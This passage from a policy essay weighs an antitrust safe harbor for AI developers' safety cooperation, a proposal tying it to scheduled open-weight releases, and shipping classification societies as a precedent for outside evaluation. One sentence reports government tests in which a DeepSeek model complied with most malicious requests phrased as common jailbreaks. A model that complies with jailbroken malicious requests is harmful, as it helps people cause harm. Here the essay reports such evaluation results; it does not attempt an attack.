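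A company that pauses on its own or invites an evaluator in runs little legal risk. Companies can also warn rivals about an attack fairly safely, provided they don't discuss prices or release dates. They most need legal protection when they coordinate on pace, the second of Amodei's steps.

The leading developers have asked Congress for an antitrust "safe harbor" to cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring companies that claim this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The companies could then cooperate on safety at the frontier, and everyone else would get American alternatives to Qwen and DeepSeek.

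The proposal addresses a real problem, since American open releases are irregular and businesses can't plan around them. The think tank also cites US government tests in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models.

But the trade makes safety cooperation depend on publishing models, which can reduce safety because nobody can recall a published model. A company that considers its models too dangerous to publish would lose the protection, although its knowledge of threats might be the most valuable to share. A schedule would also put pressure on evaluators to approve a model in time. The think tank concedes that few models would be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and unlikely to expose their owners' trade secrets. Publishing only models weaker than the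 best open one would reduce the risk, but those wouldn't win many users away from Chinese models.

Another argument against any safe harbour is that companies allowed to discuss safety together can also agree to do less of it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. A narrow exemption for sharing information about threats, with a record that officials can inspect, seems easier to defend than a general one. An American exemption also wouldn't protect a company from European competition law, which can apply to agreements made abroad.

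### What happened with ships

Private inspection has a long history in shipping. In the eighteenth century, insurers who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London began to grade ships to judge the risk. Their successors, called classification societies, write technical rules, inspect ships and issue certificates. Insurers and cargo owners ask for these certificates, and many governments let the societies carry out official inspections on their behalf. A Norwegian society can therefore inspect a Greek-owned, Panamanian-flagged ship in South Korea.

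The shipowner now pays the classification society and can move to a more lenient one, much as an AI developer can choose its evaluators. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. The year before, it had switched to the Italian society RINA, which had certified it. French courts convicted RINA of carelessness, along with the oil company Total, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

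Governments responded by supervising the inspectors. The EU gave the Commission power to fine classification societies, and European port officials detain unsafe ships and publish how each society's ships perform. The insurer Allianz counted 26 large ships lost worldwide in 2023, down from more than 200 a year in the early 1990s. The societies' work can't explain all of that fall, because better navigation and stricter public rules must have contributed.

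A ship's certificates have force largely because the ship needs insurance and has to enter ports, where officials can hold it. Cloud companies, app stores and chip suppliers could play a roughly similar role for hosted models by refusing to deal with a developer that had no outside evaluation, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own server doesn't need any of them.
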